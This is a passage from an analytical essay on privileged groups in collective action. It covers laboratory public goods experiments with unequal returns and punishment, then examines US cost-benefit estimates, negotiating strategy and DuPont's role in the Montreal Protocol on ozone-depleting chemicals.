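With three players and a return of 0.5, this game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a token in the fund returns only 0.5 to the player who gave it but 1.5 to the group as a whole. Players usually contribute a fair amount at first and less as the rounds go on.

Now raise one player's return to 1.5. This player gains 0.5 from every token they contribute, whatever the others do, and so does best by giving all 20. The group is now privileged in Olson's sense. The table compares it with a normal group, in which all three players have a return of 0.5:

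| | Normal group: each member | Privileged group: high-benefit member | Privileged group: each low-benefit member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the high-benefit member contributes | – | 30 | 30 |
| Everyone contributes everything | 30 | 90 | 30 |

If only the high-benefit member contributes, all three end up with 30. If the other two also contribute, they still end up with 30 each, and the high-benefit member gets the entire gain, rising from 30 to 90. Each token from a low-benefit member returns 0.5 to each of the two, so with these numbers they only break even as a pair.

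### One member with a high return

Reuben and Riedl (2007), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, used exactly these returns. They put 81 people at the University of Amsterdam into groups of three, which stayed together for ten rounds. Players knew the other members' returns but not their identities. In some groups, players saw what the others had contributed and could then pay to punish them. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. A player who cared only about money would not pay to punish, but earlier experiments had found that people often do, and that contributions rise as a result.

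| Average per round | Normal, no punishment | Privileged, no punishment | Normal, with punishment | Privileged, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's total contribution (maximum 60) | 12.6 | 26.0 | 47.2 | 37.1 |
| High-benefit member's contribution | – | 17.0 | – | 18.4 |
| Each low-benefit member's contribution | 4.2 | 4.5 | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| High-benefit member's earnings | – | 42.0 | – | 52.4 |
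| Each low-benefit member's earnings | 22.1 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 24.2 |

Without punishment, privileged groups contributed about twice as much as normal ones, but still less than half of the maximum. Almost all of the difference came from the high-benefit member. The other two gave about the same as members of a normal group, so the large contribution didn't change how much they gave, though they gave so little that it could not have fallen much. By the last round, privileged groups were contributing about 20 tokens, the total we would expect if one member gave everything and the others gave nothing.

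The high-benefit members gave less than pure self-interest would predict. They lost 0.5 for each token they kept, yet they kept three of their 20 on average, and they gave less after rounds in which the others had given little. Reuben and Riedl interpret this as punishment of free riders, which fits their finding that the pattern disappeared once players could punish one another directly.

Olson's "exploitation of the great by the small" was mild in these groups. The high-benefit member made about 65% of the contributions and received 60% of the benefits. With punishment, the exploitation reversed, as the high-benefit member made only half of the contributions but still received 60% of the benefits.

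Punishment raised contributions by almost 35 tokens in normal groups but by only 11 in privileged ones. Total contributions with punishment were 47.2 in normal groups and 37.1 in privileged ones, but there were only six groups of each kind and the difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that privileged groups lost their advantage than that they did worse. But their low-benefit members did contribute significantly less than their counterparts in normal groups. Punishment also left these members worse off, made the high-benefit member better off, and doubled the spread of earnings within privileged groups. This resembles the outcome under Snidal's coercive leader.

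### Why punishment worked less well

Players in privileged groups punished about as much as those in normal groups, but to less effect. High-benefit members punished others with little regard for how much they had given, except that they punished far less when everyone had contributed everything. Low-benefit members punished those who gave less than they did, but they also punished the high-benefit member simply for having the higher return, especially in the early rounds.

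Low-benefit members who had contributed nothing also responded less to punishment in privileged groups, raising their contributions about half as much as in normal groups. Reuben and Riedl suggest that the players disagreed about what was fair. In a normal group, a contribution is clearly generous because the giver loses by it. In a privileged group, the high-benefit member's contribution may look selfish, and the low-benefit members may feel that they do not deserve to be punished for keeping their tokens. They had a good case, since the two low-benefit members, taken together, would have gained nothing if either had contributed more, and only the high-benefit member would have benefited.

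Part of the difference appeared in the first round, before any punishment, when low-benefit members gave 6.5 tokens in privileged groups and 12.8 in normal ones. Those in privileged groups seem to have expected less of themselves, or expected the others to demand less.

### Valuing the good more or producing more of it

A member can gain from contributing alone either because they value the good more than the others do or because they are better at producing it. Kölle (2015) compared these two cases in an experiment with 138 students in Cologne. Groups of three played ten rounds without punishment and then ten rounds with it. In some groups, every member had a return of 0.5. In others, as in Reuben and Riedl's experiment, one member valued the good three times as much as the other two did. In the third kind of group, everyone valued the good equally, but each token from one member counted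 as three.

The strong member's incentive is identical in both kinds of privileged group, because a token they contribute pays them 1.5. What differs is how much it pays the others. A token from a member who values the good more pays each of the others 0.5, whereas a token from a more capable member pays them 1.5. The table shows what this does to earnings:

| | Strong member | Each of the others |
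|---|---|---|
| One values the good more: only that member contributes | 30 | 30 |
| One values the good more: everyone contributes everything | 90 | 30 |
| One is more capable: only that member contributes | 30 | 50 |
| One is more capable: everyone contributes everything | 50 | 50 |

In both cases, the other two members earn the same whether they both contribute everything or both contribute nothing. But the other two members' contributions create a large inequality when the strong member values the good more, and remove one when the strong member is more capable.

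| Average contribution (maximum 20) | Equal groups | One values the good more | One is more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishment: strong member | – | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| Without punishment: each of the others | 9.5 | 6.4 | 12.6 |
| Without punishment: average member | 9.5 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| With punishment: strong member | – | 18.0 | 19.8 |
| With punishment: each of the others | 16.5 | 10.3 | 18.4 |
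| With punishment: average member | 16.5 | 12.8 | 18.9 |

Without punishment, the two kinds of strong member contributed almost the same amount, but the others gave twice as much when the strong member was more capable. Kölle also examined how contributions in one round related to those in the previous round. The other two members responded to each other in both cases, but they responded to the strong member only when that member was more capable. A contribution can therefore prompt others to contribute even if it is not a sacrifice, since the more capable member also made a profit on every token.

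In Kölle's experiment, unlike Reuben and Riedl's in Amsterdam, groups in which one member valued the good more did no better than equal groups even without punishment. The other members each contributed about three tokens less, which cancelled out the strong member's extra contribution. The results may differ because Kölle's equal groups contributed more than twice as much as Reuben and Riedl's, so free riders had more to cut. If so, a large stake adds most to a group that would otherwise contribute very little.

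Punishment again worked least well when one member valued the good more. Average contributions fell in five of these 16 groups once players could punish, but rose in every group of the other two types. In the groups where one member valued the good more, players who gave less than another member escaped punishment by that member 78% of the time, compared with 43% in equal groups and 27% in groups with a more capable member. Half of Reuben and Riedl's explanation was that people also reacted differently to punishment, but Kölle found no clear difference.

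Disagreement about fairness may also matter less than it seems. In *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020) first asked people how much members with unequal returns ought to contribute. They then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed, and let the members punish one another. The groups could cooperate even when their members disagreed.

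### Numbers or stakes

Reuben and Riedl changed the stakes but kept the number of players at three. Other experiments changed the group size and kept the marginal return fixed. Isaac and Walker compared groups of 4 and 10 in *Group size effects in public goods provision* (1988). Larger groups did worse if the return fell as the group grew, but not if it stayed the same.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 experiments with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 because critics thought a group of ten was too small to behave like a large group. No player had a return above 1, so no group was privileged. The groups of 40 and 100 provided the good more efficiently than the smaller ones. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, this advantage appeared when the return was 0.3, but size had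 no significant effect when it was 0.75.

Hardin's efficacious subgroup may help to explain this. With a return of 0.3, four people who each contribute a token get back 1.2 each, but three get back only 0.9. So k, the smallest number of contributors who gain without help from anyone else, is 4 whether the group has 4 members or 100. A single free rider in the group of four leaves the other three with a loss, while four contributors in the group of 100 gain even if the other 96 do nothing. With a return of 0.75, two contributors are enough in a group of any size, so a group of four can have two free riders and its contributors still gain.

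Holding the return fixed also makes cooperation more valuable in a larger group. At a return of 0.3, a token is worth 1.2 in total to a group of four and 30 to a group of 100. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, removed this advantage by keeping players' earnings the same across group sizes when everyone cooperated, when no one did, when only one player did, and when all but one did. Cooperation then fell as the number of players rose. They attribute this to greater uncertainty about what the others will do, which supports Hume's point about two neighbours and a thousand.

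More people can therefore make cooperation both more rewarding and more uncertain. The return has a more consistent effect than group size. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, ran two studies with more than 2,100 participants in groups of 3, 9 and 30. Contributions rose with the return but not with group size. For any given contribution by the others, participants' willingness to cooperate hardly changed. They gave more when the return was high mainly because they expected others to give more too.

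### Unequal resources

A rich member does not necessarily gain more from each token they contribute. In *Does reducing inequality increase cooperation?* by Ramalingam and Stoddard (2021), groups of four received 200 tokens a round, split either equally or with 80 each for two members and 20 each for the other two. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so even a rich member lost by contributing alone. Unequal groups cooperated less, mainly because the rich gave a smaller share of what they had. Some of these groups received equal incomes after 20 rounds, but they still cooperated less than groups that had been equal from the beginning.

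Rich members can also avoid punishment for giving less than they could if others cannot see their wealth. In *Norm Enforcement with Incomplete Information*, De Geest and Kingsley gave two members of each group 30 tokens and the other two 10, and allowed punishment. When everyone could see how many tokens each member had, the members expected one another to contribute everything. When they could see only contributions, rich members could give 10 and pass for poor members who had given everything. The others tended not to punish a contribution of 10, because they did not want to punish someone who really was poor. This supports Gowa's argument that private information hinders cooperation, although a very large state or firm would find it harder to pass for a small one.

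In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) varied both income and productivity in an experiment with more than 1,600 people. In the linear game, pairs gained the most overall when the more productive player also had the larger income. These pairs contributed about 70% of their tokens, the same as equal pairs, but more of the tokens came from the more productive player. When the less productive player had the larger income, pairs contributed only about 55%.

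The result changed when both players received 20 tokens if their combined contributions reached a threshold and nothing otherwise. Pairs with unequal incomes reached the threshold less often, whichever player was more productive. These pairs had several reasonable ways to divide the contributions. If one player has 36 tokens, the other has 12 and they need 24, they can each give 12 tokens or each give half their income. The richer player does better under the first rule and the poorer player under the second.

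Two of the five kinds of pair in the threshold game fit Olson's definition of a privileged group, because one player could reach the threshold alone for less than the reward of 20. In one, both players had 24 tokens and the more productive player needed only 16 to succeed alone. These pairs and the equal pairs were among the most successful. In the other, the more productive player would have had to spend all 12 of their tokens to succeed alone, while a partner with 36 spent nothing. These pairs failed significantly more often than equal ones, although the more productive player could have profited in every round by providing the good alone. That player may have thought it unfair to do so, or may have expected the richer partner to contribute.

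### Whether an example attracts followers

Many people follow a leader in the linear game, although they have no financial reason to, because contributing a token loses them the same amount whatever the others do. Researchers can measure this by asking participants how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Gächter and Marino Fages report that most people are either free riders or conditional cooperators, who give more when others do, and that the proportions are similar in small and large groups. A large contributor can therefore set an example in a group of 30 as well as in a group of three, provided the others know about the contribution and it changes how much they expect the rest of the group to give.

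How players respond to a partner's contribution also depends on the type of good. In the linear games of Wang and colleagues, players gave more after their partner had given more. In the threshold games, the relationship was weak or negative. If one player has already covered most of the cost, the other can give less and still get the reward. This fits the critical-mass theorists' claim that the same large contribution can encourage others to contribute or allow them to hold back, depending on the production function.

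In all these games, players chose simultaneously, so a strong member could influence the others only through what they remembered from earlier rounds. A state that announces a ban before negotiations begin sets a more visible example.

### From students to states and firms

The players in these experiments had little at stake. In Amsterdam they earned about €14 for an hour, and in Cologne about €17 for an hour and a half. Isaac and colleagues rewarded most of their participants with course credit, worth up to 3 points on a 100-point scale. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the sizes of the effects about how much a government would spend or a company would give up.

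Experiments are better at testing cause and effect. The player with the high return is chosen at random, not for being richer, more generous or better connected. When the others respond to a more capable member but ignore one who values the good more, we can be fairly confident that the pattern of benefits is responsible. We can then ask whether states differ in how much they value a good or in how well they can produce it. A country that expects many cases of skin cancer is like the member who values the good more. A firm that develops a cheap substitute for CFCs and shares it is more like Kölle's capable member.

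The high-benefit players who kept tokens even though this lowered their own earnings are a weaker guide to how governments and firms behave. A government has analysts who can point out that it is hurting its own interests, but it also has voters who may object to paying for foreigners who do nothing. A firm answers to shareholders, who may care less about fairness. We cannot tell from the experiments which of these influences is stronger.

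In the linear game, a high-benefit player gains as much from the last token as from the first, so the game also leaves out Olson's reason for expecting the largest member to stop early.

Most importantly, players in Reuben and Riedl's and Kölle's games could not talk, sign contracts or pay one another to contribute. The high-benefit player could have offered the others part of the 60 tokens it stood to gain from their cooperation, which would have left all three better off. States can make such offers in a treaty, and they can also choose cheaper punishments. De Geest and Kingsley cite the economist Waichman, who compares the trade sanctions against CFCs with peer punishment. But a country that blocks imports may help its own producers, whereas a player in the laboratory always pays to punish. A dominant state that can pay others and threaten their trade may therefore achieve more than the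 high-benefit players did, though not simply because it has the most to gain.

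## Did the United States stand to gain from acting alone on ozone?

Outside the laboratory, we have to rely on estimates of who would gain from providing a collective good alone. In EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the US Environmental Protection Agency compared what controls on CFCs would cost Americans with what they would save them. It did this for the Montreal Protocol and for a case in which the United States carried out the treaty's terms and no other country did. The economist Scott Barrett reproduced the results in *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), and Sunstein took them from Barrett. In billions of 1985 dollars, they are:

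| | United States acts alone | Other countries join the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to Americans | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to Americans | 21 | 21 |
| Net gain | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | 65 | 170 |

### Applying Olson's condition

By acting alone, the United States would have received benefits worth $1,373 billion at a cost of $21 billion, and it would still have come out ahead if the true benefit had been 98% lower. Olson calls a group privileged if the good is worth more to at least one member than its whole cost, so on these figures the world's states were a privileged group, whatever the ozone layer was worth to the other states.

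Almost all of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. EPA expected that, without controls, ozone loss would cause about 3.7 million additional deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2075, and it valued each death avoided at $3 million. The gains from healthier crops and fisheries, fewer cataracts and longer-lasting plastics came to only tens of billions of dollars.

The costs were low because industry was using CFCs wastefully. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (2024), a folder of White House papers on stratospheric ozone, includes an EPA official's draft Senate testimony from May 1987. In it, the official described how American firms might cut their CFC use by up to 30% with existing technology, for about 15 cents a kilogram. They could recycle metal-cleaning solvents, test car air conditioners for leaks with a different gas, and package food in paper instead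 of foam. The official estimated that a cut of this size would cost about $700 million by 2000.

EPA's figures also allow a rough test of Olson's other condition, which concerns how much of the good a member will provide. Under one of the agency's options, the United States would cut its CFC use by 80% while other countries stopped at the treaty's 50%. The additional cut would have brought Americans another $14 billion in benefits at an added cost of $3 billion. The United States therefore had reason to do more than the treaty required, even if no other country did.

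### A delay in the loss of ozone

The gain from acting alone was large, but it would not have lasted. Sunstein gives these projections of how much of the ozone layer would disappear:

| | Loss by 2050 | Loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Other countries join the treaty | 1.9% | 1.2% |

In 2050, American action alone would have prevented 5.3 percentage points of ozone loss, or 38% of what the treaty would prevent. By 2100 it would have prevented only one point, or 2% of the treaty's effect. EPA assumed that, without controls, world use of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) would grow from about one billion kilograms a year in 1986 to more than seven billion in 2050. Growth in other countries would eventually have outweighed any cut the United States could make.

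EPA still valued this delay highly because it counted the benefits to Americans born before 2075, many of whom would have lived through the decades when the delay kept the ozone layer thicker. An American born in 2100 would have gained almost nothing.

Olson's definition of a privileged group requires only that one member gain from providing some of the good. The group was therefore privileged with respect to postponing the damage, but not with respect to lasting protection of the ozone layer, which no state could provide alone, however much it spent. For that, the United States needed the cooperation of the other large producers and, in time, of the developing countries whose use of ozone-depleting chemicals was expected to grow.

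The projections for the treaty were too hopeful. In December 1987 EPA head Lee Thomas said he did not expect ozone loss beyond natural variation if the world went ahead with the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. EPA's analysis also left out evidence from March 1988 that the loss was more severe than scientists had thought. UNEP's later projections showed that ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would have kept building up under the 1987 terms. The $3,575 billion is therefore better understood as the value of successful cooperation than of the agreement governments signed in Montreal.

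### What other countries' participation was worth

The difference between the two benefit figures is what the United States stood to gain from other countries' cuts:

3,575 − 1,373 = 2,202

This $2,202 billion was about 62% of the total benefit to Americans and more than 100 times the treaty's cost to them. The American cost was $21 billion with or without the treaty, so the whole $2,202 billion would have been additional gain. This explains why a country that would profit from acting alone also worked so hard for a treaty. The United States could have spent a great deal on persuading, paying or threatening other governments and still have come out ahead.

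The treaty's strictness mattered much less than participation. EPA estimated that if countries only froze their CFC use at the 1986 level, Americans would gain $3,314 billion at a cost of $7 billion. Going from a freeze to the Montreal terms added $261 billion in benefits and $14 billion in costs. The stricter terms were well worth adopting, but participation was worth more than eight times as much. In these projections, a freeze achieved so much because it prevented the sevenfold growth. If American officials had believed such figures, they would have had good reason to push for deep cuts, but also to accept shallower ones if the alternative was no agreement.

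The same figures show that the United States could not convincingly threaten to do nothing unless others acted, because inaction would cost it $1,352 billion. Other governments could wait, expecting it to go ahead anyway. To influence them, the United States would need to threaten something else. Olson had identified the same bargaining problem for the largest member of any group.

### The aerosol ban and the years of waiting

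The United States acted early. After scientists warned of the danger in 1974, American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before the federal government acted. In May 1977, EPA and the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban CFCs as propellants in all but essential aerosols, and the bans took effect in stages from 1978 (Nangle 1989, *Stratospheric Ozone*). American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%, according to Sunstein. The ban cost little because manufacturers could switch to other propellants, some of them cheaper than CFCs.

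Thomas Gladwin, Judith Ugelow and Ingo Walter of New York University estimated in Siebert's *Global Environmental Resources* (1982) that the ban had reduced the American share of world CFC emissions from about 50% to roughly 20%. They argued that by acting first, the United States had given the rest of the world a "free ride" and might have seriously weakened its own bargaining position. As one of the main polluters, it had been able to offer cuts in return for other countries' cuts, but it was becoming mainly a victim of their pollution and had less to trade.

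Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter also expected further action by the United States alone to cost it an enormous amount and achieve little. They were right that the easy cuts in aerosols had already been made, but they were writing before EPA had published its estimates of deaths from skin cancer or found many cheap ways to reduce other uses of CFCs. EPA later reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

American policy in the early 1980s was closer to their view. EPA suggested in October 1980 that it might freeze emissions from other uses of CFCs, but it never completed the rule. In 1982, members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The next year EPA told Congress that it had no immediate plans for further controls. Meanwhile, manufacturers found new uses for CFCs and world production began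 to rise again, according to the Clinton White House's *Environmental Quality*. Nangle records that by 1986 the combined output of the two main CFCs was almost back to its 1974 peak.

This delay is a problem for a simple version of the privileged-group account. If the United States could gain more than a trillion dollars by making cuts alone, it should not have waited most of a decade. The best explanation is that a member acts on the gain it expects. Officials in 1982 doubted that the danger was real, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to regulate. No one in the government had added up the benefits as EPA later did.

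Some of the pressure to resume came from outside the administration. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act required EPA to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and so endanger public health. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the agency in 1984 for failing to do so. In the settlement, EPA agreed to propose new rules by May 1987 or explain why none were necessary.

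### The negotiating position of 1986–87

In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to ban CFCs in aerosols. Because it had already banned them at home, it would have gained from the agreement at almost no extra cost. In November 1986 the State Department adopted far more ambitious goals, which would also require new sacrifices from American industry. According to the White House papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, the department wanted an early freeze on emissions of the most damaging chemicals, long-term cuts of up to 95%, and regular reviews of the science.

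The administration was divided over these goals. By April 1987 the international talks had produced a draft with a freeze, a 20% cut two years later and a possible further cut of 30%. A White House paper from May shows that all the American agencies accepted the freeze and generally accepted the 20% cut, although some wanted the cut to take effect only if the parties voted for it after another scientific review. They disagreed about the further 30%. There was also some concern about restricting halons, which had defence uses.

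Sunstein describes the dispute within the administration as mainly between EPA, which wanted strict controls, and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that oversees federal spending and regulation, which was sceptical of them. The Senate was much less divided, voting 80–2 in 1987 to ask President Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt and automatic cut of at least 50%, and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. The administration's dispute shifted after the president's Council of Economic Advisers produced its own study. It found that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls, whether one used industry's estimate or EPA's.

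The United States kept asking for cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community preferred no more than a freeze or a 20% cut. The 50% cut in the Montreal Protocol was a compromise. Canada, Norway, Finland and New Zealand also pushed for stricter controls than the Community would accept.

### Benevolent or coercive leadership

The aerosol ban broadly fits Snidal's description of a benevolent leader, which provides a good while others free ride. Sunstein cites the American cuts as an example of a hegemon providing a public good, but adds that we might instead call them a reduction of harm. The distinction matters because the United States had been the largest user of CFCs, and a country that stops damaging something its neighbours depend on is not generous in quite the same way as one that builds something for them.

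By 1987 American policy was partly coercive. The May paper in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library says that restricting trade with countries outside the treaty was meant to encourage them to join and to prevent them from profiting at the expense of those that did. American agencies agreed that strong trade measures were needed, covering both CFCs and products containing them. Thomas wrote in draft testimony that if the talks failed, the United States would consider acting alone or with "like-minded" countries, and would try to choose measures that gave it "maximum leverage" over the others.

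The threat to block imports from countries without controls was more credible than a threat to keep polluting, because carrying it out might help the United States instead of hurting it. Blocking those imports would protect American companies from competitors that could still use cheap CFCs.

The Americans had also become more careful about acting first. In the spring of 1987 EPA asked a court to let it postpone its decision on new domestic rules until December, because EPA and the State Department believed that announcing a proposal before the talks ended in September could unsettle them. The government would have had no reason to wait if it had only wanted to provide the good, whether or not other countries contributed. The aerosol ban had given away much of what the United States could have offered in return for contributions, and a government seeking them had good reason not to repeat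 that.

But the United States could not dictate terms. It settled for about half the reduction it had wanted. The White House paper reports that there was already wide international agreement on banning imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so many states were willing to impose this penalty together. The paper also raises the concern that developing countries might outvote the United States, and the question of whether American negotiators should press for weighted voting. A state that could force others to comply would have had less reason to worry about the voting rules.

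In 1987, the United States therefore acted more like the largest partner in a hard negotiation than like either of Snidal's leaders. It could threaten other countries' trade and had a strong incentive to do so, but it needed their agreement for most of what it hoped to gain.

### Few producers, but no agreement

The history before 1987 also counts against the idea that having few important members is enough to produce collective action. A small number of industrial countries made most of the world's CFCs, and the members of the European Community negotiated largely as a bloc. The producing countries had known about the danger since 1974, and UNEP had made the ozone layer one of its priorities in 1976. Yet the talks were deadlocked through 1984, and the Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no controls because governments could not agree on whether to restrict aerosols.

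The producers disagreed about who should bear the cost. A worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols would have cost the United States almost nothing but would have been expensive for Britain, which earned a good deal of foreign exchange by exporting the chemicals. European governments also thought the science was too speculative to justify large costs. Gowa had this kind of difficulty in mind when she warned against assuming that small groups will cooperate easily.

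The number of major CFC producers hardly changed between 1985 and 1987, and more countries took part in the final talks, with over sixty represented in Montreal. But the evidence of harm, the expected cost of replacing CFCs, and the positions of the United States and its largest producer, DuPont, all changed. Having few major producers may have made it easier to reach an agreement after these changes, but it had not been enough to produce one before.

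### How far we can trust the estimates

EPA's estimates depend heavily on the discount rate, the rate at which an analyst reduces the value of future benefits, because the deaths they count would mostly occur many decades later. At the 2% a year EPA used, a benefit of $3 million a century from now is worth about $414,000 today. At 6%, it is worth less than $9,000. The economist Stephen DeCanio, whose work Sunstein cites, argues that choosing a low rate reflected some concern for future generations. But these were future generations of Americans, so the choice doesn't show that the United States was acting for the benefit of other countries.

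A higher discount rate weakens the case for acting alone but probably does not reverse it. EPA repeated its calculation for the treaty at 6% and found that the benefits from avoided cancer deaths were still about 12 times the costs. If the benefits of acting alone fell in the same proportion, they would be about 4.6 times the costs. They might fall by less, since acting alone brings most of its benefits earlier than the treaty does. The cost estimate is also uncertain, because EPA assumed that firms would quickly adopt the cheapest methods. It put the cost of its strictest option at $24 billion to $65 billion. Even if acting alone had cost $65 billion, the original estimate of the benefits would be 21 times as large.

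The number of deaths in EPA's projection may be a bigger problem. Sunstein also reports a rough worldwide estimate, which builds on a 1997 Canadian study and puts the treaty's benefits between 1987 and 2060 at $1,131 billion and its costs at $235 billion. Those worldwide benefits are less than a third of what EPA expected for the United States alone. One reason is that the later estimate ends in 2060, before most of the deaths in EPA's projection would occur. It counts about 333,500 deaths avoided worldwide, compared with up to 3.7 million in the United States in EPA's analysis.

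On the later estimate, the world would gain less than $5 for each dollar it spent. If the American ratio of benefits to costs under the treaty was the same as the world's, and acting alone would have secured 38% of the American benefits, as in EPA's figures, the United States would have gained roughly $1.85 for each dollar it spent acting alone. It would still have met Olson's condition, but by a much smaller margin, and an error in either assumption could eliminate that margin.

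A more recent EPA estimate gives some support to the agency's original projection. *Montreal protocol 1987*, an undated summary of the treaty, reports an EPA estimate that Americans born between 1890 and 2100 will avoid about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer if countries carry out the treaty in full. This figure is still in the millions, though it is lower than the one from 1988 despite covering more generations and a stricter treaty.

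### Whether the estimates changed the decision

American officials could not have relied on EPA's exact figures when the United States signed the treaty in 1987, because the agency published its final analysis eleven months later, in August 1988. The analysis included the case of acting alone only for comparison.

Draft testimony from May 1987 already included estimates that uncontrolled growth in CFC use would cause about 2 million premature deaths in the United States, and that a worldwide cut of 50% would prevent 1.9 million of them. But the State Department had adopted its goals in November 1986, before the Council of Economic Advisers completed its study. Cost-benefit analysis therefore helps explain why the supporters of strict controls won the argument within the administration, but it is less useful for explaining why they wanted them.

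Other accounts give more credit to individuals and institutions. In his history of the negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson thinks the most important reason for the 50% cut was that a group of activist American officials took an extreme position and held to it for months, despite growing opposition at home and abroad. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, emphasised the role of scientists, and subtitled his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), "Science Serving Public Policy". In 1986 NASA and the World Meteorological Organization published a detailed review concluding that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. The discovery of the ozone hole had already made the danger much easier for the public to imagine.

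UNEP also deserves some of the credit. It had sponsored meetings on ozone for years, and a small group of delegation heads drafted the text with the 20% and 30% cuts at a UNEP session in Geneva in April 1987. This text gave governments a compromise to work from that was neither the American nor the European proposal.

These accounts are compatible with the claim that the United States stood to gain. Someone still had to identify and estimate the gain, then persuade a divided government to act on it. With less determined officials, the United States might have accepted a freeze. But even determined officials would have had a harder time if the Council of Economic Advisers' study had found that the treaty would cost Americans more than it saved them.

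### The contrast with Kyoto

American policy on climate change suggests that the United States was less willing to act when it did not expect to gain. It was the largest source of greenhouse gases, as it had been of CFCs, but Sunstein puts its share at between a fifth and a quarter of world emissions, compared with almost half of CFC use in the mid-1970s. William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would most likely cost the country $325 billion, about 15 times EPA's figure for the ozone treaty before adjusting for inflation. In prominent studies, the projected benefits to Americans were much smaller than the costs. The Senate, which had voted 80–2 for strong action on ozone, voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from new limits. When Sunstein published a shorter version of his argument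 in 2008, Daniel Magraw replied that it understated the differences between the two problems and that governments may act for reasons other than costs and benefits. Sunstein's comparison cannot prove that the expected gain made the difference, but it shows that a dominant state will not necessarily lead, even on a problem to which it contributes more than any other country.

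## Did DuPont's change of position decide the matter?

DuPont is a second candidate for the dominant actor in the ozone case. It made more CFCs than any other company and opposed controls on them for more than a decade. In September 1986 it endorsed an international limit, and a year later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, call DuPont's decision the critical moment in the controversy. Whether they are right depends on how much of the industry DuPont controlled, why it changed its position, and how strict a limit it was willing to accept.

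### A small industry with one large company

Few companies made CFCs. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981) lists nineteen that reported their output. Eight were in Western Europe, five in the United States, four in Japan, and one each in Australia and Canada. The Canadian company was DuPont's. Four small producers in India and Argentina had reported in earlier years, and the Soviet bloc and China also made CFCs.

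In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. CFCs were cheap for their weight, so shipping them far was rarely profitable and producers mostly served nearby markets. DuPont was therefore much more dominant in the United States than abroad.

In 1986, DuPont made about half of the American output of the five main CFCs, based on the production allowances in the US federal regulations, which reflect what each company produced that year (eCFR, *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*). Its share was 41% for the two most common, CFC-11 and CFC-12, and 73% for CFC-113, which electronics manufacturers used to clean circuit boards. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989) reports that all the companies reporting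 to the trade association made 749,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986. Half of that came from the European Community. DuPont's American plants made about 13% of the total, although the company also had plants abroad.

If DuPont had simply stopped making CFCs, other companies would still have made most of the world's supply, and they could have expanded to serve DuPont's customers.

### From resistance to a phase-out

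When scientists first warned about CFCs in the mid-1970s, DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. In the meantime, it told Congress that regulators could safely wait two or three years. It also warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans.

DuPont's customers did not wait for it to change its position. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other companies followed. This put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. By the time the federal ban on CFC aerosols took effect, American manufacturers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market. This left them with more capacity than they needed, and CFC prices, after inflation, hardly changed for more than a decade.

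According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. In 1980 EPA proposed to extend controls beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. The threat of regulation soon faded, as the Reagan administration was unsympathetic and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont then stopped funding research into substitutes because its managers reasoned that nobody would buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were still on sale.

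In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began a review of the evidence. By then, growing sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales. In almost every scenario they tested, continued growth caused a significant loss of ozone. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed. DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its own change of position before announcing the decision in September.

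DuPont said in the statement it circulated that month that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, and it called only for a limit on them while research continued. It objected when American negotiators asked for far deeper cuts. EPA wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont eventually supported the treaty's 50% cut because it expected American law to be stricter if the talks failed. It also wanted assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

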